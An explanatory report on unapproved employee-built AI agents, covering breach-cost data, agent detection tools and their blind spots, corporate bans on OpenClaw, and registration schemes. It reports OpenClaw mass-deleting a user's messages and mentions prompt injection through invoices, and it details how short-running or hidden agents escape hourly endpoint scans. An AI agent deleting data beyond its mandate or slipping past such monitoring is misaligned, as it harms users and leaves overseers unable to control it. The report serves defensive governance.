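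The $670,000 is the difference in average breach cost between organisations with a high level of shadow AI ($4.74 million) and those with little or none ($4.07 million). These averages include breaches that had nothing to do with shadow AI. Breaches that did involve shadow AI cost $4.63 million on average, about $190,000 more than the overall average of $4.44 million.

Many organisations were probably guessing at their level of shadow AI. In the same edition, IBM reports that 63% had no policies for managing AI or detecting shadow AI. Of the 37% that did, 34% regularly audited for unapproved AI, which is about one in eight organisations in the whole sample.

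Even with perfect measurements, the $670,000 gap wouldn't show that shadow AI makes breaches more expensive. Larger organisations have more employees who might use it and more to lose in a breach. Organisations with weak security may fail to control AI and also take longer to contain an intruder. Causation could also run the other way, because a long and expensive investigation is more likely to find unapproved tools. IBM examined each of 30 cost factors on its own, so its method can't distinguish between these explanations.

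Differences between countries alone could produce the gap. American organisations made up 11% of the sample, about 66 of the 600, and their breaches cost an average of $10.22 million, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026). If each organisation counts equally, the others' breaches must have averaged about $3.73 million. The published averages also imply that about 331 organisations were in the high group and 269 in the low, if those groups cover the whole sample.

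If shadow AI had no effect on cost, but 52 of the 66 American organisations happened to be in the high group, that group would average about $4.75 million and the low group about $4.06 million, almost exactly the published result. The split is invented, but an analysis that doesn't compare similar organisations can't rule it out.

IBM (2026) has since published a new edition, covering breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) and ComplexDiscovery report that the share of organisations with a shadow AI incident more than doubled.

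| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations reporting a shadow AI incident | 20% | 43% |
| Average cost of breaches involving shadow AI | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |
| Average cost of all breaches | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| Difference | $0.19 million | $0.40 million |

The rise probably reflects some real growth, since more employees now use AI. But each edition studies a different set of organisations, and companies that have started looking for shadow AI will find more of it. According to ComplexDiscovery, the researchers chose the sample by judgement rather than at random, and they say it favours organisations with more mature security programmes. The costs are estimated from interviews rather than taken from company accounts. Neither summary updates the $670,000 comparison. That figure covers breaches from March 2024 to February 2025, mostly before employees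 could build an agent by describing it in a few sentences.

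## How organisations find agents nobody registered

An employer that doesn't know about an agent can't restrict it, repair it or switch it off. Discovery means finding out which agents exist in an organisation, who runs them and what they can access. Finding agents is harder than finding chatbots, which most employees use through a few well-known websites, because agents leave different traces depending on how people built them.

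The finance analyst could have described her invoice agent in an online agent builder and let it run on the builder's servers, or she could have had a chatbot write a short Python script and run it on her work laptop every Monday. The table shows where her employer might find each version.

| Where the employer looks | Agent in an online builder | Script on her laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Network logs | Her visits to the builder's website | A connection to a model provider, if the laptop's traffic passes through the company's network |
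| Software inventory | Nothing | Python, but not the script |
| Continuous device telemetry | Her browser's activity | The script's connections and any programs it starts |
| OAuth grant list | The builder's access to her mailbox, if she granted it | The script's access to her mailbox, if it uses OAuth |
| Builder's admin console | The agent and its maker | Nothing |
| Registry | The agent, if the builder reports to the registry | Nothing, unless she registers it |

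### What each source misses

Many companies send web traffic through a proxy, a server that logs which services each device connects to. Discovery software compares the log with a catalogue of known services. Microsoft's catalogue lists more than 31,000 applications, according to Canale and Soulis, and the software can't discover any that aren't listed. If the analyst ran her script, the log would show that her laptop connected to a model provider, but not whether the connection came from the script or from an approved coding assistant that used the same provider. The log would show nothing if she worked from home without the proxy, or if the model ran on the laptop itself.

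Researchers can learn more from encrypted traffic by measuring the size and timing of its packets. Canale and Soulis cite one study that inferred the topic of 53% of an AI assistant's responses this way, and others that identified which agent or model had produced the traffic. The method requires equipment on the network and specially trained models, and it gives only a probability. It can also reveal what employees discuss with AI, which an employer doesn't need to know in order to find an agent.

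A software inventory lists the programs on each device, using records that installers leave behind. It works well for commercial coding assistants. But a Python script written by an analyst is only a text file, so the inventory would show Python, which many people have for other reasons, and not the script. An inventory also doesn't show whether anyone uses a program.

Continuous telemetry records each program start, network connection and address lookup as it happens. A rule could flag any program that looks up a model provider's address and starts a command line. This would catch a script that runs for only a few seconds, but the company would have to store and search a lot of data about everything else its employees do. Canale and Soulis describe this approach but did not test it.

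The list of OAuth grants may be the best evidence of an agent that runs on an outside service, because the service usually needs a grant to read company mail. At Vercel, an employee connected an AI app to a work account, and attackers later used the app. A review of grants might have alerted the company to it before then. But the list shows an app's name and permissions, not whether a model chooses its actions, so a calendar app and an agent can look alike. The list also misses a script that works through an employee's logged-in browser.

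An agent builder's own console gives a more complete list of the agents made with that builder. Microsoft's *Discover and protect your Copilot Studio AI Agents (Preview)* says that Defender, the company's security software, can automatically find every custom agent employees have made in Copilot Studio, if the employer has the right licences and turns the feature on. The employer would still need another source to find agents made in a different company's builder.

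*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the logs that engineering teams already keep of their calls to models. The system would register any undeclared AI project that appears in those logs. This should help find projects that engineers launch without a review. It probably wouldn't find the analyst's agent, because someone who writes a script in a morning is unlikely to connect it to a monitoring service.

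### Six layers of evidence on a laptop

Canale and Soulis divide the traces an agent can leave on a Windows computer into six layers. They compared Claude Code with a home-made Python script that imitated an agent.

| Layer | Claude Code | Home-made script |
|---|---|---|
| Software identity | A named program in a known folder | None, only Python |
| Running processes | Started two kinds of command line | Started a command line |
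| Network | Connected to Anthropic's service | Connected to Anthropic's service |
| Installation | Editor extension, software package and launcher | None |
| Configuration | Settings and data folders | None |
| History | Recent activity in its project folder | None |

The script's two traces exist only while it runs. An hour after it stops, Windows may still have a record that Python ran, but not that Python was running an agent. By contrast, an employer can find Claude Code even when nobody is using it.

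The same study sorts agents and related software into nine classes: command-line coding agents, desktop agents, AI code editors, editor extensions, programs that run models locally, browsers with built-in agents, programming frameworks, home-made agents, and supporting software such as MCP servers. Tools that are less like finished products tend to leave fewer lasting traces. The analyst's script might leave even fewer than the script in the table. If it reads her mail and updates the ledger through web requests, it never starts a command line, so its connection to the model provider may be the only sign of an agent.

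### Behavioural twins

Security software has long caught unknown malware by its behaviour. Home-made agents are hard to catch this way because they keep a connection open and run commands, and ordinary software does this too. When a programmer installs a software package, for example, the installer may download files and run commands at the same time.

Canale and Soulis state the problem formally. They describe the footprint of a running program *p* as a pair:

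*x*(*p*) = (*β*(*p*), *ι*(*p*))

- *β*(*p*) is its behaviour, such as which programs it starts and the number, length and timing of its connections.
- *ι*(*p*) is its identity, meaning any text that names a particular product or service, such as a publisher's signature or the address of a model provider. Generic names such as python.exe count as behaviour, because they don't identify a product.

Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins if *β*(*a*) = *β*(*b*) but *ι*(*a*) ≠ *ι*(*b*). For example, *a* could be an agent that contacts a language model every five seconds and runs commands. Its twin *b* could run the same commands on the same schedule but contact a public list of software packages instead.

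A detector that uses only behaviour has *β* as its only input. Since *β*(*a*) = *β*(*b*), it must give both programs the same result. It either flags both, which is a false alarm for *b*, or flags neither and misses *a*. More training data can't help, because the detector would still get the same input for both.

Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the proof is trivial. Its practical importance depends on how closely real agents resemble ordinary software. Behaviour can't distinguish an agent from software that behaves identically, but real agents may differ in ways that a simple rule ignores. For example, models often send their answers a few words at a time, and an agent may start its next command just after an answer ends. A detector that measured this timing would still use only behaviour, but it might separate many agents from ordinary automation.

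A connection to a model provider shows that a program uses a model, but not that it acts on the answers. Canale and Soulis therefore combine this evidence with what the program does. Their main rule for home-made agents flags a program if it is connected to a model and has started a command line or a similar program, directly or through another program.

### The Agent Detector experiment

Agent Detector, an open-source program for Windows, scans a laptop every hour and compares what it finds with a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for model services.

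Identifying the service is the difficult part, because Windows lists each connection by a numerical address. Anthropic publishes address ranges that only its own service uses, so the address alone identifies it. Other providers, including OpenAI, use content-delivery networks and so share addresses with unrelated websites. For these providers, Agent Detector checks the DNS cache, a temporary record of names the laptop recently looked up. It treats a match on a shared address as weak evidence, so it reports an agent with enough confidence only if it also finds a command line.

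Canale and Soulis tested the program on one laptop with three groups of software:

- **Twelve synthetic agents.** Most contacted a real model service every five seconds with an invalid key, received an error and sent a harmless command to a command line. Others used a local server in place of a model, controlled a browser, or worked only intermittently.
- **Three AI components that were not agents.** These were an MCP server, a program that loaded a file named like part of a local model, and a script that called a model but had no tools.
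- **Nine harmless programs.** Three were behavioural twins of agents, five did routine programming jobs such as installing a package, and one had inherited a setting that pointed to a model service.

Each test lasted about half a minute, during which Agent Detector scanned three times. Canale and Soulis ran the full set of tests five times with an ordinary user's permissions and five times as an administrator. They also tested three simpler methods. The first looked for the names of known AI programs. The second, the "interpreter rule", flagged Python and similar programs that had a secure web connection and had started a command line. The third, the "any-process rule", flagged any kind of program that met both conditions. The table shows what each method flagged in most of the five ordinary-user runs.

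| Method | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless programs flagged (of 9) | AI components flagged (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Any-process rule | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the installation of a software package, so about 30% of their alarms were false. Outside the test programs, the any-process rule also flagged a code editor and part of Windows. The search for known names could not find any of the synthetic agents because none had a product name.

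Agent Detector is less reliable than its perfect score suggests. It found two of the agents in only three of the five runs. In every administrator run, it missed the intermittent agent and found the other 11.

Canale and Soulis also used the tests to improve Agent Detector. An early version wrongly flagged the harmless program with the inherited setting, and the next version missed all four agents whose providers used content-delivery networks. They fixed both problems and then, as they acknowledge, reported results on the same test programs. The other eight agents and eight harmless programs did not prompt these fixes, and Agent Detector classified all of them correctly in most runs. Even if the programs were a random sample of real software, which they were not, eight out of eight would still be compatible with a true success rate as low as 63%, using a 95% confidence interval.

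A test with only nine harmless programs can't show how many false alarms a company would get, because it can't distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1% from zero. Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 laptops have a shadow agent, and a detector finds all ten but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 990. About half of its alarms would be false.

Canale and Soulis also checked the real AI tools on the laptop. Agent Detector gave the expected answer for all nine on their list, including three that had been uninstalled but had left folders behind. The script that produced the expected answers read the same kinds of records as Agent Detector, so this was not a fully independent test. A scan took a median of 0.15 seconds, so scanning time is unlikely to stop a company from using it.

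### Why timing matters

In the main tests, the scans began seconds after each agent started. An hourly scan of a real laptop would rarely run so soon after an agent started, so Canale and Soulis ran two more experiments.

In the first test, researchers scanned an intermittent agent 40 times at random intervals over about seven minutes. The agent had a connection open during 18 scans, and Agent Detector found it in 15 of the 40 (38%). This agent used a service with its own address range. When a provider uses shared addresses, Agent Detector needs to detect both the connection and a command line in the same scan, which happened only four times. Its chance of finding an agent that uses such a provider might therefore be closer to one in ten per scan.

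In the second experiment, agents each kept one connection open to a provider with shared addresses for six minutes. Agent Detector identified the provider in 168 of 288 scans, but never after the first 295 seconds, because by then the names had expired from the DNS cache. It stopped identifying connections to OpenAI within 55 seconds. An hourly scan would usually miss an agent that keeps the same connection open all morning.

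Agent Detector also missed an agent that had finished running before the scan, one that used a model service the program couldn't identify, and one that ran in a separate system inside the laptop. Canale and Soulis say their program is meant to find agents that well-meaning employees use openly, not those that someone is determined to hide.

If the analyst's script runs for five minutes every Monday, an hourly scan has a one-in-twelve chance of running at the same time. If the scan then has a one-in-three chance of finding the script, the overall chance of finding it is one in 36 each week. The chance of finding it at least once in 52 weeks is about 77% (1 − (35/36)^52), if each week is independent. But Agent Detector scans two minutes after an employee logs on and then every hour, so it could miss the script every week if the analyst always starts it half an hour after logging on.

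### Commercial products

In 2026, several security companies released products for finding agents on employees' devices. Microsoft's is the best documented. In June, *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) announced that Defender could find more than 20 types of agent on Windows and macOS. According to Microsoft's instructions for the preview, which cover Windows, discovery starts automatically on any device that meets the requirements, which include a Plan 2 licence and an active copy of Defender Antivirus.

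For each agent, Defender shows the device, the user, when it first found the agent and any MCP servers the agent uses. It also shows whether the agent can act without asking for approval. Nearly all the agents behind the deletions in Cyera's collection could do this. A map shows what the agent could reach through its user's accounts. In Shteinberg's example, a ChatGPT desktop app has no cloud permissions of its own, but its user's Amazon account gives it a path to stored files and an encryption key.

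These features depend on a list of named AI products. Canale and Soulis found nothing in Microsoft's documentation about detecting agents without a product name, so Defender would probably miss the analyst's script. The list may also include products that aren't agents, such as Ollama Desktop, which runs language models on a laptop but doesn't by itself meet the three conditions for an agent.

In May 2026, the "Shadow AI" page in Microsoft's administration software could detect only OpenClaw, a personal agent that can run commands and edit files. By late August, the page listed seven products, but administrators could use it to block only OpenClaw (Microsoft, 2026). *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* (Miller, 2026) describes the agents that Defender helps protect from abuse as a "narrow but important range".

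Tanium's AgentSight looks for agents, local models and MCP servers on Windows, macOS and Linux (Sugue, 2026, *Tanium launches AgentSight to govern AI tools on endpoints*). Bitdefender's product lists AI assistants, local models and MCP servers on Windows and scores the risks in their settings (The Hacker News, 2026, *Product Walkthrough*). Both sources describe what the products are meant to do, without measuring how many agents they find.

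Columbus (2026) reports in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* that an unnamed Fortune 500 customer of CrowdStrike, another security company, turned on agent discovery in August and found 18,000 agents on its devices. The customer had approved only 300. CrowdStrike's president used the figures to introduce the discovery product.

A company that approved 300 agents and then found 18,000 would have a very large number of unapproved agents if both numbers counted the same thing. But detection products can count agents differently. Microsoft counts each combination of user, device and type of agent once, so 3,000 programmers with three tools on each of two computers would produce 18,000 entries. Comparing that number with 300 approvals would make sense if each approval covered one installation, but would be misleading if each covered a whole product or project.

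### What registries add

Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in its Agent 365 product since May. Once a company connects a supported platform, such as Salesforce's, Amazon's or Google's, Agent 365 copies that platform's agents into the registry, so the total can include agents that nobody has reviewed.

Automatic registration makes the registry more complete, but an entry no longer shows that anyone asked for permission. If the analyst builds her agent on a connected platform, it may appear in the registry with her listed as its owner, even if nobody approved it.

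Microsoft is giving agents from connected platforms their own identities in Entra, its system for managing accounts. An administrator can then distinguish an agent from a person and revoke the agent's access without locking out the employee. This could stop logs from recording an agent's actions under the employee's name, but only for agents that use their own identities.

Agent inventories are starting to include local agents. Microsoft's Defender inventory lists agents found on devices alongside those made with Microsoft's own agent-building tools and on some other cloud platforms. This saves administrators from checking several consoles, but the inventory misses any agent that none of these sources detects.

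### Silent scans, notices and privacy

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it opens a window that names the tool and links to the company's AI policy, but it doesn't block anything. The employee has to tick a box to close the window, which returns at every scan that still finds the agent. Microsoft's scans, by contrast, "run silently on managed devices; end users are not notified or affected", according to Microsoft guidance quoted by Canale and Soulis.

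Notices are useful because many employees don't know the rules, as the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey found. The analyst learns from a notice whom to ask while she is still working with the agent. The company also gets a record that it informed her, but the record is weak because any program running under her account, including her own agent, could create the same one.

False alarms interrupt employees who did nothing wrong, and employees may start closing the hourly notices without reading them. Some may move their agents to personal devices, where the agents would be harder to count. Canale and Soulis haven't tested the notices on a workforce, so there is no evidence yet that the notices change what employees do. They recommend a silent trial first, so that a company can correct false alarms before it interrupts anyone.

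An employer can tell everyone in advance about a silent scan, which doesn't show a notice for each finding. French employers must announce it, because they may not collect personal information about an employee through a device they haven't told the employee about. A French company with at least 50 employees must also consult its works council, which represents staff, before it introduces a way to monitor their activity.

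Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, an employer also needs a legal basis for the scans. Canale and Soulis suggest relying on the employer's legitimate interest in protecting its systems. Consent would rarely work, because employees often can't refuse freely. When the analyst ticks the box, she confirms that she has received information but doesn't agree to monitoring.

Even a scan that never reads prompts or files can reveal a lot about a person. Hourly records of an active agent show when someone works with it, and a manager could misuse them to judge how hard that person works. The records could also show work that never happened. On the test laptop, Agent Detector listed two background services as active, but these run whether or not anyone is using their apps. Removing names from a report gives limited protection, because a work laptop usually has one user.

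Besides detecting an agent, Microsoft's Shadow AI page can show how many requests it made and how much data it sent, if the company also uses Microsoft's service for routing internet traffic. Continuous telemetry records the programs started by every employee, including those who have never used an agent. It is also one of the few ways to catch a script that runs for only a few seconds, so an employer that wants to find more home-made agents may have to monitor everyone more closely.

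An employer that only wants to know how common agents are doesn't need records that name staff. It could tell staff about a short silent trial, keep only the totals for each tool and delete the rest. If it wants to contact the people who run the agents, it needs their names and would have to decide who can see those names and for how long.

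## What employers do: bans, approved alternatives and registration

An employer that finds unapproved agents, or expects to, can ban them, offer staff an approved tool instead, or let staff keep agents they register. It can also combine these responses, for example by blocking one product, buying another and keeping a list of what people build with it. The table shows what would happen to the finance analyst's invoice agent under each response.

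| Response | How it should work | Main cost | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Staff obey the rule, or software blocks the agent | The time that agents would have saved, and the work of enforcement | She goes back to copying figures on Mondays |
| Approved alternative | Staff prefer a safer tool that does the same job | Licences, a security review and support | She rebuilds the agent in a tool that IT manages |
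| Registration | IT learns which agents exist and limits what each can do | Reviewers' time, and the risk of approving a bad agent | She keeps it, with less access and her name on it |

Banning employee-built agents means losing the time they save, which is easy to overlook because it isn't recorded as an expense. If a company had 60 agents and each saved three hours a week, a ban would lose 180 hours a week, roughly the work of five full-time employees. However, some agents save no time, and a single agent that wrongly deletes data could cancel out years of savings.

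### What OpenClaw does

The clearest examples of bans concern OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. He first called it Clawdbot, then Moltbot after Anthropic raised a trademark issue, and finally OpenClaw at the end of January 2026.

OpenClaw can run on the user's own computer, where it reads and writes files, runs scripts and operates the mouse and keyboard. According to BizHankook's *'AI-Focused' Naver and Kakao*, it also links to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and can book flights, manage a calendar and send messages. Users extend it by installing "skills". Goldman (2026) explains in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* that a skill is much like an app, except that OpenClaw itself decides when to use it and how to combine it with others. A small mistake in the permissions can therefore have large consequences.

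Some of OpenClaw's weaknesses are ordinary security faults. Asia Business Daily's *AI Agent "Opeunkeullo" That Operates Your PC For You* mentions reports of exposed API keys, the secret codes that let a program use an online service in its owner's name. Some people ran OpenClaw without basic security settings, and a skill from a stranger can contain malicious code. OpenClaw is also vulnerable to prompt injection.

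Developers can fix many of these faults, but they can't remove the agent's ability to act on its own, which is what people want it for. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, told Goldman that giving such systems more access makes them both more interesting and more dangerous. Even experts face this danger. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that in late February, OpenClaw suddenly began mass-deleting the messages of Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab.

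### The restrictions of early 2026

Several companies have restricted OpenClaw. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* excerpts a WIRED report on some of the first cases. On 26 January Jason Grad, the head of Massive, which sells internet proxy tools, told his 20 employees to keep the agent off company hardware and away from work-linked accounts, before any of them had installed it. Three days later, an employee of the software company Valere posted about OpenClaw in a channel for new technology worth trying, and the company's president quickly replied that it was strictly banned.

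A Meta executive, speaking anonymously, said he had warned his team that they could be fired for putting OpenClaw on their usual work computers. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans*, an AI incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, describes this as a ban by Meta, but the executive's account is evidence only of one manager's order to his own team.

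In early February, the South Korean companies Naver (which runs the country's main search engine), Kakao (a messaging company) and Danggeun (a second-hand marketplace) told all employees not to use OpenClaw at work. Kakao said its ban, which covered its internal network and work devices, was to protect company information, according to *AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026). Danggeun also blocked Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents. These were the first restrictions on a particular AI tool in Korea since companies and public bodies limited the use of the Chinese model DeepSeek a year earlier.

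None of these accounts gives the number of employees who used OpenClaw before and after the ban. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* says that use kept growing despite the warnings, but this refers to OpenClaw users in general and doesn't show that anyone at Kakao or Naver ignored the ban.

A ban's wording determines which agents it covers. If the analyst runs OpenClaw on her home computer and connects it to her work mailbox, she might not be breaking a rule that covers only work devices and the internal network, but she would be breaking Grad's, which also covers work-linked accounts. An employer could enforce the rule on accounts by requiring an administrator to approve any OAuth grant to an outside app.

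Employers can block a named product more easily than a home-made agent. Canale and Soulis note that employers already have tools that can block a particular program or connections to a particular domain. These tools could stop OpenClaw, but the analyst's home-made script runs in Python, which the company may need for other work, and may call a model service that the company has approved. A ban on home-made agents therefore depends mostly on employees' cooperation unless the employer monitors their computers closely.

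### What followed the bans

Some of the companies soon approved other agents. In June 2026, about four months after Naver restricted OpenClaw, Anthropic (2026) announced that Naver had deployed Claude Code across its entire engineering organisation and that thousands of engineers were using it. Like OpenClaw, Claude Code can run commands and edit files, so Naver evidently objected to using an agent it hadn't vetted and couldn't control, rather than to agents in general.

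In 2023 Samsung allowed staff to use ChatGPT, and within about twenty days three engineers had entered confidential source code, defect-detection algorithms and the transcript of a meeting. A list of approved tools wouldn't have prevented this leak, because the engineers were using a tool the company permitted. Samsung then banned generative AI tools. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, Samsung's IT services arm was deploying Claude to employees across Samsung Electronics, including Claude Code and Cowork, an agent for office work. Anthropic sells these products, so its announcement is good evidence of the deals but not of how well the products work.

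Kakao found a commercial use for the agent it had restricted. Digital Today's *Kakao PlayMCP supports integration with open source AI OpenClaw* reports that Kakao connected OpenClaw to PlayMCP, its developer platform, which offers Kakao's own services and about 200 outside MCP servers. The two decisions are fairly consistent, because a customer who connects OpenClaw to a personal calendar puts mainly personal data at risk, whereas an employee could expose Kakao's internal systems.

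A week after its ban, Valere let its research team run OpenClaw on an old computer to look for flaws and ways to fix them. The team recommended limiting who could give the agent orders and putting a password on its control panel if the panel was reachable from the internet. They also wrote that users have to "accept that the bot can be tricked". Valere's chief executive, Guy Pistone, then gave a team 60 days to make OpenClaw safe enough for business use, and said the company would otherwise give up on it.

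OpenClaw's developers have since tried to meet such objections. On 29 September, *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026) announced a version for organisations. It is meant to separate trusted from untrusted work, run agents in restricted environments, give administrators detailed control over permissions and keep records for auditors. The project began at OpenAI, which donated it to the OpenClaw Foundation. Red Hat and Nvidia have helped to develop it.

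Lin writes that IT departments in most organisations ban platforms like OpenClaw by default. He bases this on feedback from organisations and gives no survey or percentage. The claim is plausible, but it also helps justify his product, and "most" could mean most of the organisations that talked to the project. Even Lin recommended the enterprise version only for internal pilots at that stage, with a full release planned for later in the year.

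### Do bans drive use underground?

Critics often argue that bans make matters worse. Goyal's *Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure* (2026) is a typical example from the trade press. Canale and Soulis similarly argue for informing employees instead of blocking their tools, because an organisation that blocks agents pushes their users towards personal devices and web interfaces and loses the partial view it had of their use.

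The argument combines a ban's effect on the amount of unapproved use with its effect on how much of that use the company can see, and a ban can improve one while worsening the other. Suppose 100 employees use an unapproved tool and the company can see 80 of them. A ban persuades 70 to stop, but the other 30 move to their own devices, where the company can see none of them. Both supporters and critics of the ban could cite this result as proof. Whether the company is safer depends on what the remaining 30 do and whether it could have stopped them while it could still see them.

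Measuring these effects requires a count of use before and after a ban, including on personal devices, and none of the evidence usually cited for the claim includes one. The University of Melbourne and KPMG survey found the most rule-breaking among employees who reported a ban, but a ban itself adds a rule that employees can break. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) describes a more concrete case, in which a community bank employee used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, birth dates and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank reported the event to the US securities regulator in May 2026. The case shows that employees can use personal devices to reach unapproved AI, but not that a ban led this employee to do so. The bank blocked unapproved AI sites only after the event.

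One of 27 Australian infrastructure operators reported no shadow AI and credited early, comprehensive blocking. Its timing may have mattered, since it acted before employees got used to ChatGPT. But its leaders would also have reported no shadow AI if employees had moved all their use to phones the leaders couldn't see, so this single report can't establish whether the block worked.

Agents should be harder to use secretly than chatbots. An employee can photograph a document with her phone and ask a chatbot about it without connecting anything to a company system, but an agent that fills in the ledger needs access to it. If the employer accepts logins only from work devices and blocks unapproved OAuth grants, the agent will stop working if she moves it to a home computer. She could still get around the block by running a script through her logged-in browser on the work laptop. Even so, the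 agent's need for access suggests that well-enforced limits would work better against agents than the experience with chatbots implies.

### The "bring your own AI" model

In Bello and Hastings' model of five levels of governance for employees' personal AI accounts, prohibition leaves risk close to the baseline. This result follows from how the model defines a ban, though Canale and Soulis cite it as a finding.

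The model counts seven kinds of technical control, including tools that block websites, stop sensitive data from leaving, and manage who can open which files. Its main measure of what remains uncontrolled is the "framework gap", the share of the protection in standard AI risk frameworks that an employer can't enforce. Bello and Hastings assume that only a quarter of that protection is enforceable when employees own the accounts, which gives a starting gap of about 0.77. Controls then reduce it:

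gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.90 × *c*)

Here *c* is the share of the seven controls that the employer uses. The following values come from that formula.

| Level | Controls in use | Framework gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prohibition | 0 of 7 | 0.77 |
| 2. Awareness | 1 of 7 | 0.67 |
| 3. Guardrails | 3 of 7 | 0.47 |
| 4. Integrated | 6 of 7 | 0.18 |
| 5. Optimised | 7 of 7 | 0.08 |

Level 1 is a written ban with no technical controls, so *c* is zero and the gap stays at its starting value. The ban and the baseline share a row because the model doesn't account for employees who might obey the ban.

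An enforced ban would score differently. A company that blocks AI websites uses one of the seven controls and scores 0.67. If it also uses software that controls access to cloud services and software that stops sensitive data from leaving the company, it scores 0.47. Level 3 has the same score, even though it also includes training and an approved tool, because Bello and Hastings left training, accountability and approved alternatives out of the calculation. They thought that numbers for those effects would suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

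The model therefore can't show that approved alternatives work better than bans, although readers could easily think it does. Bello and Hastings acknowledge much of this. They call the model "directional", not empirical. They varied the assumed value of a quarter from 0.15 to 0.40 without changing the order of the levels, but they explain that the structure of the equations guarantees that order. It is fair to conclude, even without a model, that a rule nobody enforces or follows achieves nothing.

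### Do approved tools replace unapproved ones?

No original study has been found for the claim, often repeated in articles on shadow AI, that giving employees approved tools cuts unauthorised use by 89%. Without one, readers can't tell whose use fell, over what period, or whether anyone measured it, so the figure is not evidence that approved tools reduce unauthorised use.

Healthcare provides some weaker evidence. TechRadar's *Healthcare workers are making a worrying amount of security mistakes at work* reports research in which shadow AI use in the sector fell from 87% to 71% in a year. That is a relative fall of 18%, whereas an 89% cut would have taken it to about 10%. Over the same year, the share of healthcare organisations using software to stop sensitive data from reaching AI tools rose from 31% to 54%, so even this smaller fall can't be attributed entirely to approved tools.

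The reasons people give for using unapproved tools suggest that approved ones can only partly replace them. In a Wolters Kluwer survey of healthcare staff, described by eMarketer, half of those who had used unapproved AI products wanted a faster workflow. About a third said they had no approved tool or that the approved ones lacked a function they needed. Among users with more than five years' experience, 29% cited curiosity and experimentation (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). A good approved tool would help the group that lacked one and probably many of those who wanted to work faster, but it wouldn't satisfy people who want to try the newest tools. Wolters Kluwer sells an AI product to hospitals, and its survey covered AI tools in general, not agents specifically.

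Unlike a replacement for a chatbot, a replacement for an agent needs access to the systems the agent uses. The analyst will give up her agent only if the approved builder can reach both her mailbox and the ledger. If IT approves a builder but blocks its connection to the ledger as too risky, the builder can't do her job, and she has as much reason as before to keep her agent.

Companies that have adopted approved agents have published more about the rollout than about its results. Anthropic's announcement gives the number of Naver engineers with Claude Code, but not how many had used unapproved agents before or stopped afterwards. Lin quotes an OpenAI employee saying that the company's internal OpenClaw agent finds and fixes broken software within moments of an alert, but the employee is a satisfied user at the company where the project began. An employer could measure the effect by counting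 unapproved agents in two similar departments, giving only one an approved tool for building agents, and counting again six months later.

### Registering the invoice agent

Employers that use registration accept that employees will build agents, and try to keep track of each one and limit what it can do. Reviewing the agents can take a lot of time. If a company has 1,000 agents and a full review takes three working days, reviewing them all would take one person 3,000 working days, or more than 13 years. Slow reviews would also recreate the delays that lead many employees to use unapproved tools.

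Tiered approval keeps the full review for the agents that could do the most damage, much as companies ranked their spreadsheets after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A simple scheme might have three tiers:

| Tier | What the agent can do | What its owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Read ordinary company data and report to its owner | A five-minute registration form |
| Middle | Read confidential data, or change records that someone can easily restore | A two-hour check of its access |
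| High | Move money, delete data, write to outsiders or use HR records | A three-day review, including independent tests |

If 900 of the 1,000 agents were in the low tier, 90 in the middle and ten in the high tier, the work would fall from 3,000 days to about 64. The saving depends on putting agents in the right tier. Employees may not know everything their agents can access, so the tier should be based on the permissions an agent holds rather than its owner's description.

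The invoice agent belongs in the middle tier if it only adds ledger lines that a person later checks. If the company's payment system pays whatever is in the ledger, the same agent is moving money and belongs in the high tier. The reviewer can't tell which applies from the code or the list of permissions, so they have to ask what happens to the agent's output.

Narrow permissions would then give the agent less access than the analyst has. A mail rule could copy supplier invoices to a separate mailbox, the only one the agent could read. In the ledger, the agent could add draft lines but not approve them, delete anything or change a supplier's bank details. It couldn't send email. A hidden instruction in an invoice could still lead the agent to write a wrong draft, but the agent couldn't forward her mail or redirect a payment. It would need its own account, because any limits on the analyst's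 account would also restrict her. The log would then also show which entries the agent made.

These limits make the agent less convenient, because the analyst has to spend part of the time she saved approving drafts. She may also start approving them without reading them, though an automatic comparison of the totals would still catch some mistakes.

Government advice on OpenClaw has also favoured conditions over a ban. On 5 February 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned that a badly configured OpenClaw could expose users to cyberattacks and data leaks. According to BizHankook, the ministry advised organisations to check whether their OpenClaw agents were exposed to the public internet and to strengthen identity checks and access control, but didn't tell them to stop using OpenClaw. Organisations can take these steps only for the agents they know about.

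A named owner answers for the agent. The analyst would have to deal with its mistakes, tell IT if its task changes, and hand it over when she leaves. A team name is a poor substitute because each member can assume that someone else is watching the agent. The company could add a question about agents to the checklist it already uses when people change jobs.

An expiry date makes an agent stop unless its owner renews it, for example every six months. This shuts down forgotten agents that would otherwise keep running on a schedule. In Canale and Soulis's growth model, it raises the share of artifacts that disappear each month without anyone having to search for them. The date has to be attached to the agent's account or token, since a date in the registry alone won't stop a script. The owner also needs a warning well in advance, or the agent may stop on the day the monthly accounts are due.

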